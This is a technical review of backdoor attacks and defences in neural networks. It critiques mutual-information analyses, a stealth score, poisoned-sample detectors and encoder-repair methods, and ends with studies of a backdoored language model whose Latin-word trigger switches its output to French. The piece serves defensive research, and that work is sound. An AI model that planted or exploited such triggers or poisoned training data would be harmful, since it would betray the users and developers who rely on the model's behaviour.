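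A strong trigger also damages the picture. In the usual form of the frequency transform, a boost of 50 at one frequency changes a pixel's colour value by at most about 3 on a scale of 0 to 255, but a boost of 1,000 changes it by up to about 60. Some of the missing information may therefore have been lost before the image reached the network. Passing the same triggered images through a network trained on clean data would show how much, but the researchers report no such test. Damage to the picture cannot by itself explain why the two curves have different shapes, since both kinds of network received the same trigger.

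### A poisoned encoder, layer by layer

For MIMIC, their method of repairing poisoned encoders, Han and colleagues used MINE to estimate a different quantity, I(T_l;Z), the mutual information between the output of layer l and the encoder's final features Z. For clean images, the estimate rose with depth. For triggered images, it was negligible in every layer, so the gap was widest in the last layer. They concluded that this layer contains most of the knowledge needed for clean images.

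They support this with their theorem that I(T_l;Z) cannot fall from one layer to the next. They prove it by using Bayes' rule to show that the chain from the input through the layers to Z also holds in reverse, then applying the data processing inequality.

The proof is correct, but in a deterministic encoder the exact mutual information is H(Z) at every layer, so it cannot rise either. Most of the experiments have 2,000 clean images available for the repair. If the final features of these images all differ, the mutual information is 7.60 nats in both the first and last layers. The proof assumes nothing about training or triggers, so the theorem also holds for triggered images and for an untrained encoder with random weights. It therefore does not explain the measured rise or the gap between clean and triggered images.

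A better explanation is that later layers are easier for the critic to read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to an observer with limited computing power. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can grow through processing. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) applies a similar idea to the layers of a network:

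usable information = H(Y) − L,

where L is the cross-entropy loss of a decoder that predicts Y from the layer. The result is a lower bound on the mutual information.

Suppose Y is 1 when two random binary digits differ and 0 when they match. A linear classifier that receives the two digits can do no better than guess, so its loss is ln 2 and the usable information is zero. If a later layer computes whether the digits differ, a linear classifier can predict Y almost perfectly from that layer, and the usable information approaches 0.69 nats, even though the mutual information with Y is 0.69 nats for both the digits and the later layer.

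MINE's estimates also depend on what its critic can learn. To match first-layer activations to final features, the critic has to learn much of what the remaining layers do, while at the last layer it has very little left to learn. The early layers are also larger. In the version of ResNet-18 commonly used for CIFAR-10, the first group of blocks produces 65,536 numbers per image and the last group 8,192. The MIMIC algorithm also evaluates the critic on the same images used to train it, so memorised pairs could inflate the estimates.

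### Why the triggered values are near zero

In a deterministic encoder, H(Z) also equals I(X;Z), the information that the final features contain about the input. The estimates for triggered images therefore indirectly measure the quantity that Liu and colleagues studied, but without the noise. The flat line is consistent with the triggered images collapsing to nearly the same final features.

Small differences probably remained but were too slight for the critic to use. Han and colleagues could test this by reporting the distances between the final features of triggered images.

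Early layers can contain signs of the trigger even when the line is flat. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) studied RoBERTa, a language model, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. They poisoned 5% of the reviews, either by inserting the meaningless word "bb" or by rewriting the text in biblical style. They froze the model and trained small classifiers on the representations from different layers. Classifiers trained on the lowest layers had a very low loss on poisoned reviews but a much higher loss on clean ones. Predicting the sentiment of clean reviews required higher layers.

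The two results are compatible because a classifier can detect the trigger by separating triggered from clean inputs, whereas I(T_l;Z) over triggered inputs alone depends only on how those inputs differ from one another.

In contrastive networks, the link between trigger and target class seems to form in later layers. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* cut off a SimCLR network at different depths and trained a classifier on the output of the remaining layers. From the earliest cut to the latest, accuracy on clean images rose from 64.5% to 83.1%, and attack success rose from 15.2% to 86.4%. Tang and colleagues' classifiers learned from poisoned labels, so they could connect the trigger to the target directly, whereas the classifiers on the contrastive networks depended on whether the encoder had already placed triggered images near the target class.

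### Source classes in point-cloud autoencoders

In *Information Blackhole*, Yang and colleagues studied point-cloud autoencoders, which must keep a clean object's shape in their short code to rebuild it. The backdoored autoencoders rebuilt clean objects normally but were trained to turn any triggered object into one target shape, such as a monitor.

t-SNE plots showed triggered objects grouped by source class. The code doesn't have to preserve that class, because the desired output is a monitor whether the input was a chair or any other object. With a trigger that adds a small ball of points, the triggered codes occupied a separate region, but objects of the same class lay together inside it. With a trigger that slightly deforms the object, the triggered codes lay within or near the regions of clean objects.

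This leftover structure appears to compete with the target. Yang and colleagues measured how far the rebuilt objects were from the target shape using the Chamfer distance, which is based on the gaps between nearest points. On the ShapeNetPart dataset, the distance was 0.0016 for the added ball and 0.0221 for the deformation, which preserves more of the original geometry. The deformation also gave the larger distance in a second type of autoencoder tested on another dataset, at 0.0103 compared with 0.0009 for the ball. When they made the deformation stronger, the output shifted from the original shape towards the target. However, a stronger deformation both makes the trigger clearer and removes more of the original, so either change could explain the shift.

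Yang and colleagues describe the competition with a model in which the code of a triggered object is a sum:

Z = Z_target + a_C + ε.

Here Z_target is the code that best produces the target Y, a_C is a shift that depends only on the source class C, and ε is noise. They assume that Z_target and ε are Gaussian with independent coordinates, and that the target, the shift and the noise are independent of one another. They then prove that this code would contain more information about the target and less about the source if it lacked the shift.

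A one-dimensional example shows the size such effects can have. Let Z_target have variance 1 and ε variance 0.25, and let two equally common source classes shift the code by +1 or −1:

| Code | Information about the target, in nats | Information about the source class, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| With the class shift | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Without the class shift | 0.80 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues prove these inequalities for the Gaussian model but do not estimate either kind of information from trained networks. Their measurements are the plots, the reconstruction distances and the rank correlation between clean and triggered class distances. That correlation supports the idea that source-class structure survives.

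The model also simplifies a real encoder. If the target and the noise are unrelated to the individual object, the code can contain information only about the source class, which is at most ln 10 = 2.30 nats for ten classes. But a deterministic encoder receives only the triggered object, so every difference between two triggered codes comes from the original objects. Some of what the model treats as noise or variation in the target must therefore be information about the source. If the target is always the same monitor, H(Y) is zero and the code cannot contain any information about it, however accurate the output is.

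### Comparison with the classifier results

The measures respond differently when triggered inputs merely move closer together:

| Network and trigger | Measure | Result for triggered inputs | Lower if the cluster only shrinks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, Blend | I(X;T) with noise | Near zero | Yes |
| Classifier, frequency trigger | I(T;T′), nearest neighbours | Falls quickly to its minimum | No |
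| Contrastive network, frequency trigger | I(T;T′), nearest neighbours | Falls gradually | No |
| Poisoned encoder | I(T_l;Z), MINE | Near zero in every layer | Probably |
| Point-cloud autoencoder, three triggers | Rank correlation of class distances | Source-class structure remains | No |

The results in the first two rows agree most clearly. Both concern classifiers and a fixed pattern spread over the whole image, and two unrelated estimators indicate a large loss of content. FTrojan would match the frequency trigger more closely, but Liu and colleagues show no curve for it.

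The 2023 study goes further and concludes that supervised networks learn only the trigger from poisoned images. However, its mutual information curves cover only the frequency trigger. For patches, the researchers report attack success and accuracy, neither of which shows what happened to the image content. BadNets is a counterexample because its samples kept a high I(X;T) and formed sub-clusters. In the autoencoders, the added ball similarly produced a separate region with groups inside it. Both triggers were local and left most of the object untouched, so the type of trigger probably matters in more than one kind of network.

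How much of the input survives also depends on the training task. The best evidence is the comparison between supervised and contrastive training, which used the same trigger, architecture and estimator. The supervised networks trained for 20 passes through the data and the contrastive ones for 500, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. The result is still plausible, since a supervised network can predict the label without using the rest of a triggered image, while contrastive training encourages the network to keep some content. Autoencoders have to preserve shape for every clean input, which may be why so much source structure survives in their representations.

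Han and colleagues' flat line seems to conflict with the contrastive results, because their encoders were also trained contrastively. But one of their two attacks, BadEncoder, interferes with the training itself instead of relying on poisoned data alone. It reached an average success rate of 97.7% with a white square of 10 by 10 pixels, whereas a patch of that size reached 0.1% against SimCLR in the 2023 study. BadEncoder may therefore cause a collapse that ordinary contrastive training would resist. The flat line could also be a result of the measure used. Triggered images formed an unusually tight cluster in the SimCLR network too, and a MINE critic might have missed the differences within such a cluster. Nobody has applied both measures to the same encoder, so the published results don't show which explanation is right.

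## Whether the measurements help to detect or remove a backdoor

A defender might use mutual information to find which class contains poisoned images, or to produce a network without the backdoor. For detection, Liu and colleagues offer only a score for how well an attack blends in, and report no detection rates. Work on removal has gone further, and several methods sharply reduce attack success, although it is less clear how much mutual information contributes to the reduction.

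### The stealth score

Liu and colleagues calculate their score from the curves of I(X;T) and I(T;Y_pred):

1. Choose several points in training that cover the four phases from early learning to convergence.
2. At each point, estimate the mutual information for the clean samples of the target class, for its backdoored samples, and for the whole class.
3. Rescale all the estimates so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.
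4. Take the absolute difference between each of the three values and the average of the nine clean classes.
5. Average these differences over the chosen points, the three sets and the two kinds of mutual information.

A low score means that the target class resembles the other classes, which Liu and colleagues interpret as stealth. The first three columns of figures below are for CIFAR-10 at a poisoning ratio of 10%. For LC, the ratios are 25% and 10% of the target class.

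| Attack | I(X;T) gap | I(T;Y_pred) gap | Score | Score, CIFAR-10 at 1% | Score, SVHN at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.390 | 0.174 | 0.282 | 0.480 | 0.532 |
| WaNet | 0.326 | 0.473 | 0.400 | 0.537 | 0.583 |
| Blend | 0.392 | 0.496 | 0.444 | 0.540 | 0.615 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.533 | 0.415 | 0.474 | – | – |
| LC | 0.593 | 0.463 | 0.528 | 0.465 | 0.493 |
| FTrojan | 0.416 | 0.683 | 0.550 | – | – |

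BadNets has the lowest score in the main experiment, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the network integrates BadNets' obvious patch more smoothly than the fainter triggers. LC has the lowest score in the other two settings, but they caution that LC's different poisoning ratio complicates the comparison. They also say that BadNets' score stays low across datasets, but it rises from 0.282 on CIFAR-10 to 0.532 on SVHN.

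BadNets ranks first because of I(T;Y_pred). On I(X;T) alone, WaNet would have the lowest score on CIFAR-10 at 10%, and BadNets would have the highest of the four attacks on SVHN. Within a class, I(T;Y_pred) measures how much the network's outputs vary, so BadNets' low score mostly shows that the outputs for its images varied about as much as those for clean images.

The I(X;T) gaps also don't show the clearest difference between the attacks, because they are absolute values and so leave out the direction. I(X;T) for the backdoored samples ended above the clean classes with BadNets and near zero with Blend, but the gaps are almost the same, 0.390 for BadNets and 0.392 for Blend.

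The rescaling in step 3 also matters. Suppose the estimates for one attack span 4 nats and those for another span 2. Rescaling each attack separately would make a gap of 1 nat count as 0.25 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled the attacks separately or together.

The choice of when to measure during training has a similar effect. If a gap is 0.6 early in training and 0.1 later, averaging one early and one late measurement gives 0.35, while averaging one early and three late measurements gives 0.225. Small differences in the table, such as the 0.04 between WaNet and Blend, could easily change with these choices.

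At a poisoning ratio of 1%, the score rises for BadNets, WaNet and Blend, so poisoning fewer images appears to make these attacks less stealthy. This is partly because the backdoored samples always count for a third of the score, however few there are. To a defender who cannot pick out those samples, the attacks would look stealthier at 1%, because I(X;T) for the whole target class ends closer to that of the other classes.

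### Visible triggers and hidden ones

Liu and colleagues compared the stealth score with three standard measures of image quality. PSNR is based on the average squared change in the pixels, SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS compares the features that a separate trained network computes from the two images. BadNets did badly on all three, as expected, because its trigger is a visible patch. FTrojan had the worst stealth score even though its PSNR was above 40, which means a typical change of less than 2.6 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255.

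They describe this as a trade-off between visual stealth and stealth inside the network. Treating the two as separate properties is reasonable, but six attacks are too few to establish a trade-off. The contrast between BadNets and FTrojan again comes almost entirely from I(T;Y_pred). The gap in I(X;T) is 0.390 for BadNets and 0.416 for FTrojan, so the most visible attack and one of the least visible are nearly equal by that measure.

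### What simpler signals find

If BadNets were hard to notice inside the network, other methods that examine the network should also detect it poorly. Three simpler methods provide a comparison.

Activation clustering, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), divides the last hidden layer's representations of each class into two clusters. On MNIST with 10% of the data poisoned, it separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave an accuracy of only 58.6%, so the network's processing had made the poisoned images easier to separate.

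The spectral signatures method, from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), subtracts the class average from each representation and finds the direction in which the results vary most. It flags images far out along this direction as suspect. In that study, adding images with small coloured marks clearly increased the variation along the main directions.

Early-loss filtering, from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), sets aside the images with the lowest loss early in training, because networks learn many triggers faster than ordinary content. According to the paper, an earlier study found that networks were more accurate on clean samples than on backdoored ones at this stage, but it tested only simple BadNets attacks.

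*RPP* (2026) tested all three methods on four of the attacks that Liu and colleagues scored. The table gives the share of poisoned images that each method found:

| Attack | Stealth score | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Early-loss filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.282 | 97.8% | 93.1% | 86.4% |
| WaNet | 0.400 | 23.1% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Blend | 0.444 | 96.4% | 91.8% | 90.2% |
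| Adap-Blend | 0.474 | 88.0% | 83.6% | 50.2% |

The methods wrongly flagged between 2.8% and 10.6% of clean images. Activation clustering and spectral signatures detected BadNets most easily, though it is supposedly the stealthiest of the four attacks. The networks differed from those of Liu and colleagues, but the result agrees with their t-SNE plots, where the BadNets samples form a separate cluster.

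*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) supports the same conclusion. Without a defence, the BadNets attack had a success rate of 100%. This fell to 0.8% with activation clustering, 0.6% with spectral signatures and 7.7% with early-loss filtering. The Blend attack was harder to remove. With activation clustering, Blend's success rate averaged 31.2% with a standard deviation of 41.3 percentage points, so the defence evidently worked in some runs and failed in others.

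There is also strong evidence against relying on these methods. In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), activation clustering found none of the BadNets images, spectral signatures found 16.8% and early-loss filtering found 89.7%. The published rates imply that 10% of the training images were poisoned, which in a dataset of ten equal classes would mean that more than half of the target class was poisoned. Activation clustering always produces two clusters, even for a clean class, so it needs another rule to decide whether the class is poisoned. A rule that looks for one unusually small cluster would miss a class that is half poisoned, even if the clusters separated the poisoned images from the clean ones well.

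The low figure for spectral signatures seems to have a similar cause. The method flagged about 2.8% of all images for both BadNets and Blend, which suggests a preset limit. With such a limit, the method cannot find most of the poisoned images when 10% are poisoned. For Blend, about 98% of the flagged images were poisoned.

These failures may therefore reflect the decision rules more than the representations. But *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images do not separate well when the trigger is subtler, a single pixel. "BadNets" covers a range of patches, and some may be much harder to find than others.

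### What a defender can see

Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring mutual information during training to spot anomalies. However, their most distinctive curves are for the backdoored samples alone, so a defender would have to know which images were backdoored before plotting them, and could already delete those images.

Without that knowledge, the defender has one curve for each class. With BadNets at a poisoning ratio of 10%, I(X;T) for the whole target class stayed above that of the other classes, which might raise suspicion. With Blend, it ended up indistinguishable from theirs even at 10%, and at 1% it ended close to theirs for all four attacks. Whether the target class is higher or lower than the others also varies, so a defender could not just look for a class with unusually high values.

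Clean classes also differ from one another, and one of ten classes will always be the furthest from the average. A rule that flags this class would raise an alarm for every dataset, including clean ones. To set a sensible threshold, a defender needs to know how much the classes differ from one another in many networks trained on clean data.

For a blind test, researchers would train many networks, some on clean data and some on poisoned data, with varied attacks, target classes and poisoning ratios. The analysts would see only the mixed classes. They would fix their threshold on one group of networks, apply it to another that includes unfamiliar attacks, and report both the backdoors they found and the false alarms. The test would need many clean networks, because even with no false alarms in 30 of them, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level.

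Such a test should run activation clustering on the same networks, because estimating mutual information takes much more computation. Measuring both quantities for ten classes at four points in training requires 80 critics for each network. The network must also train with noise for I(X;T) to be meaningful, so the method does not suit an ordinary network that someone else has already trained. I(X;T) describes a whole set of images. A defender might use it to identify a suspicious class, but would still need another method to find the poisoned images in it.

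No published study appears to report detection rates from mutual information alone. Researchers can use the curves to study known backdoors, but the curves appear to be untested for finding unknown ones.

### Repairing an encoder with MIMIC

Han and colleagues use mutual information to repair an encoder that may contain a backdoor. Their method, MIMIC, trains a new encoder, the student, to imitate the suspect one, the teacher. The defender needs a small set of clean images. The student starts with random weights, so it can acquire the backdoor only through imitation. The method has three steps:

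1. Use MINE to estimate the mutual information m_l between each layer l of the teacher and its final features.
2. Convert the estimates into layer weights, β_l = α₀ + α₁(m_l − m̄)/s, where m̄ is the average estimate, s is the standard deviation, and α₀ and α₁ are constants.
3. Train the student on a sum of three losses. One makes its final features similar to the teacher's, one is the usual contrastive loss, and one compares where in the image each layer of the two networks responds most strongly. The weights β_l determine how much each layer counts in this last comparison.

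Han and colleagues tested the method against BadEncoder and against BASSL, an attack that only poisons the data. They trained a classifier on top of each encoder and averaged the results over six combinations of datasets. MEDIC, another method that starts from an untrained student, came closest to MIMIC in lowering attack success:

| Attack | Measure | No defence | MEDIC | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
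| BadEncoder | Attack success rate | 97.67% | 13.95% | 8.14% |
| BadEncoder | Accuracy on clean images | 76.30% | 65.79% | 76.77% |
| BASSL | Attack success rate | 50.68% | 10.57% | 9.84% |
| BASSL | Accuracy on clean images | 72.92% | 66.28% | 74.46% |

Han and colleagues point out that a clean classifier can also give the target label to 10% to 20% of triggered images, so some of the remaining attack success may not come from a backdoor.

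Han and colleagues report no loss of accuracy for BadEncoder, but this holds only on average. Accuracy rose by about 7 points in the two combinations with SVHN and fell by 2 to 4 points in the other four. The gain on SVHN does not depend on removing a backdoor, because accuracy on SVHN also rose, from 57.01% to 75.32%, when they applied MIMIC to a clean encoder.

They also tried the method on ordinary classifiers with three BadNets triggers. Attack success fell from 100% to between 0.01% and 5.77%, while accuracy fell by about 6 points. In one experiment with an encoder, a student that imitated only the teacher's final features, without the comparison of layers, still had an attack success rate of 69.04%, so training on clean images alone does not guarantee a student without the backdoor.

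A later paper, *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), only partly confirms the result. An adapted version of MIMIC lowered attack success at first, but attack success partly returned after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' *SSLDefender* uses mutual information differently. It maximises a mutual information objective to guide its search for a pattern that reproduces the effect of the unknown trigger. The search relies on the fact that a backdoored encoder gives very similar features to different images that carry the same trigger. The method then trains the encoder to forget the recovered pattern, while a teacher network helps to preserve the encoder's other abilities. This reduced the attack success rate of BadEncoder to around 2%.

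### Training a clean classifier on poisoned data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, tried to keep a network from learning the backdoor, without using a separate set of clean images. They trained two networks on the same poisoned data. The first was meant to capture the backdoor and little else, so they trained it for only about five passes, by which time its loss on backdoored samples was nearly zero but it had not finished learning the clean ones. The second learned to classify the images while sharing as little information as possible with the first.

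If R is the representation in the first network and Z the one in the second, the second network should minimise

β I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y) + I(Z;R).

The first two terms are the information bottleneck, with β now weighting the information about the input. The third penalises information shared with the deliberately backdoored network. None of the three is easy to calculate, so Zhang and colleagues replace them all.

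They start from an upper bound on I(Z;X) that assumes Gaussian noise in the representation Z, then set the noise to zero and keep only a penalty on the squared length of Z. At zero noise, the full bound is infinite, and so is the mutual information for continuous inputs. The penalty may still help training, but it no longer bounds I(Z;X).

For I(Z;Y), they use the ordinary classification loss, with a weight for each image:

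w = L_B / (L_B + L_C),

where L_B is the loss in the backdoored network and L_C the loss in the second one. An image with losses of 0.01 and 2 gets a weight of 0.005, so the second network almost ignores it. An image with losses of 1.5 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75.

For I(Z;R), a critic learns to give high scores to pairs (z, r) from the same image and low scores to shuffled pairs. The second network learns to make the average scores of the two groups equal. MINE uses the same two kinds of pairs, but the critic's loss here is a plain difference between averages and does not estimate mutual information in nats.

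Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six attacks, including BadNets, Blend and WaNet, and reported an average attack success rate of about 1%, with accuracy close to that of networks trained on clean data. They acknowledge that the first network may also learn some genuine features, in which case the penalty could make the second network discard useful information. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also describes large reductions in attack success, with accuracy preserved "in many settings".

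The image weights rely on the same signal as early-loss filtering. If the first network learns the poisoned images quickly, the second will learn little from them even without the penalty on I(Z;R). The low attack success rate alone therefore does not show that the penalty was the cause.

### Whether a successful repair validates the estimates

A training objective can work well even when the mutual information estimates it uses are wrong. MIMIC's layer weights, for example, do not depend on the overall scale of the estimates. If four layers have estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 4 nats, the standardised values (m_l − m̄)/s are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Estimates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 nats would give the same values and therefore the same student.

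More accurate estimates could make the method unusable. In a deterministic encoder, every layer has the same mutual information with the final features, so exact estimates would make s zero and leave the formula for the weights undefined.

Han and colleagues report that attack success rises without the weighting, which suggests that emphasising later layers helps. But their theorem already puts the layers in that order without any estimates, so a defender could choose weights that increase with depth. To show that the estimates contribute something, a study would have to compare weights based on them with these simpler weights, the same weights in random order, and weights from another estimator. Han and colleagues report none of these comparisons.

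The method of Zhang, Liu and colleagues produces no estimate of mutual information to validate. Its success supports a training procedure that avoids what a briefly trained network learns first. *SSLDefender* needs a signal that leads its search towards a working trigger, but that signal doesn't have to be an accurate measurement either. Outside backdoor research, *IB-RAR* (Xu, Perin and Picek, 2023) replaces mutual information with HSIC in a loss designed to resist adversarial examples.

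### Language models

Liu and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to language models, and no study appears to have estimated I(X;T) over triggered inputs in a language model. Simpler signals have been tested on text and code. Activation clustering found all the poisoned samples in a text dataset where 10% of the negative class was poisoned. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code. Every attack it tested could reach 100% success, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

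Recent studies of larger models mostly use probes and sparse autoencoders. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words make the model continue English text in French 98.9% of the time.

In one study, linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish French from English text by a layer's activations, recognised ordinary French in every layer. For triggered text, the probability of French they gave was near zero through much of the middle and later layers, then rose to almost 1 at the end. But corrupting the activations at the trigger's last position in any layer stopped the model from switching to French, though it also damaged the model's other abilities. The signal that causes the switch was therefore present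 even in layers where the probes detected no French.

The activations at that position must contain information about the coming switch to French, but the estimate of mutual information would be close to zero if the critic can detect only familiar signs of French. A probe trained to recognise the trigger might do better, but the defender would need to know the trigger already.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the model using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They then tested whether removing a feature prevented the language switch and whether adding it to a prompt without the trigger caused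 one.

Features often detected triggers nearly perfectly, but this did not reliably predict how well they could control the model's output. In layer 15 of the larger model, with the main type of autoencoder trained on a sample of the model's usual training text, the best features for the French and German triggers both had an F1 score of 0.946. This score accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. Adding a feature from these autoencoders could switch up to 95% of ordinary prompts to French, but only 7% to German. The model had seen very little German in training, which may explain part of the gap.

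Mutual information also can't show whether the model uses a feature to choose its answer. A feature that is active exactly when the trigger is present has the highest possible mutual information with the trigger, whether or not the model uses it. So even a reliable estimate from a language model would not show which part of the network to change. Antoun and colleagues could find this out only by intervening in the model, and the features that worked best were in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.
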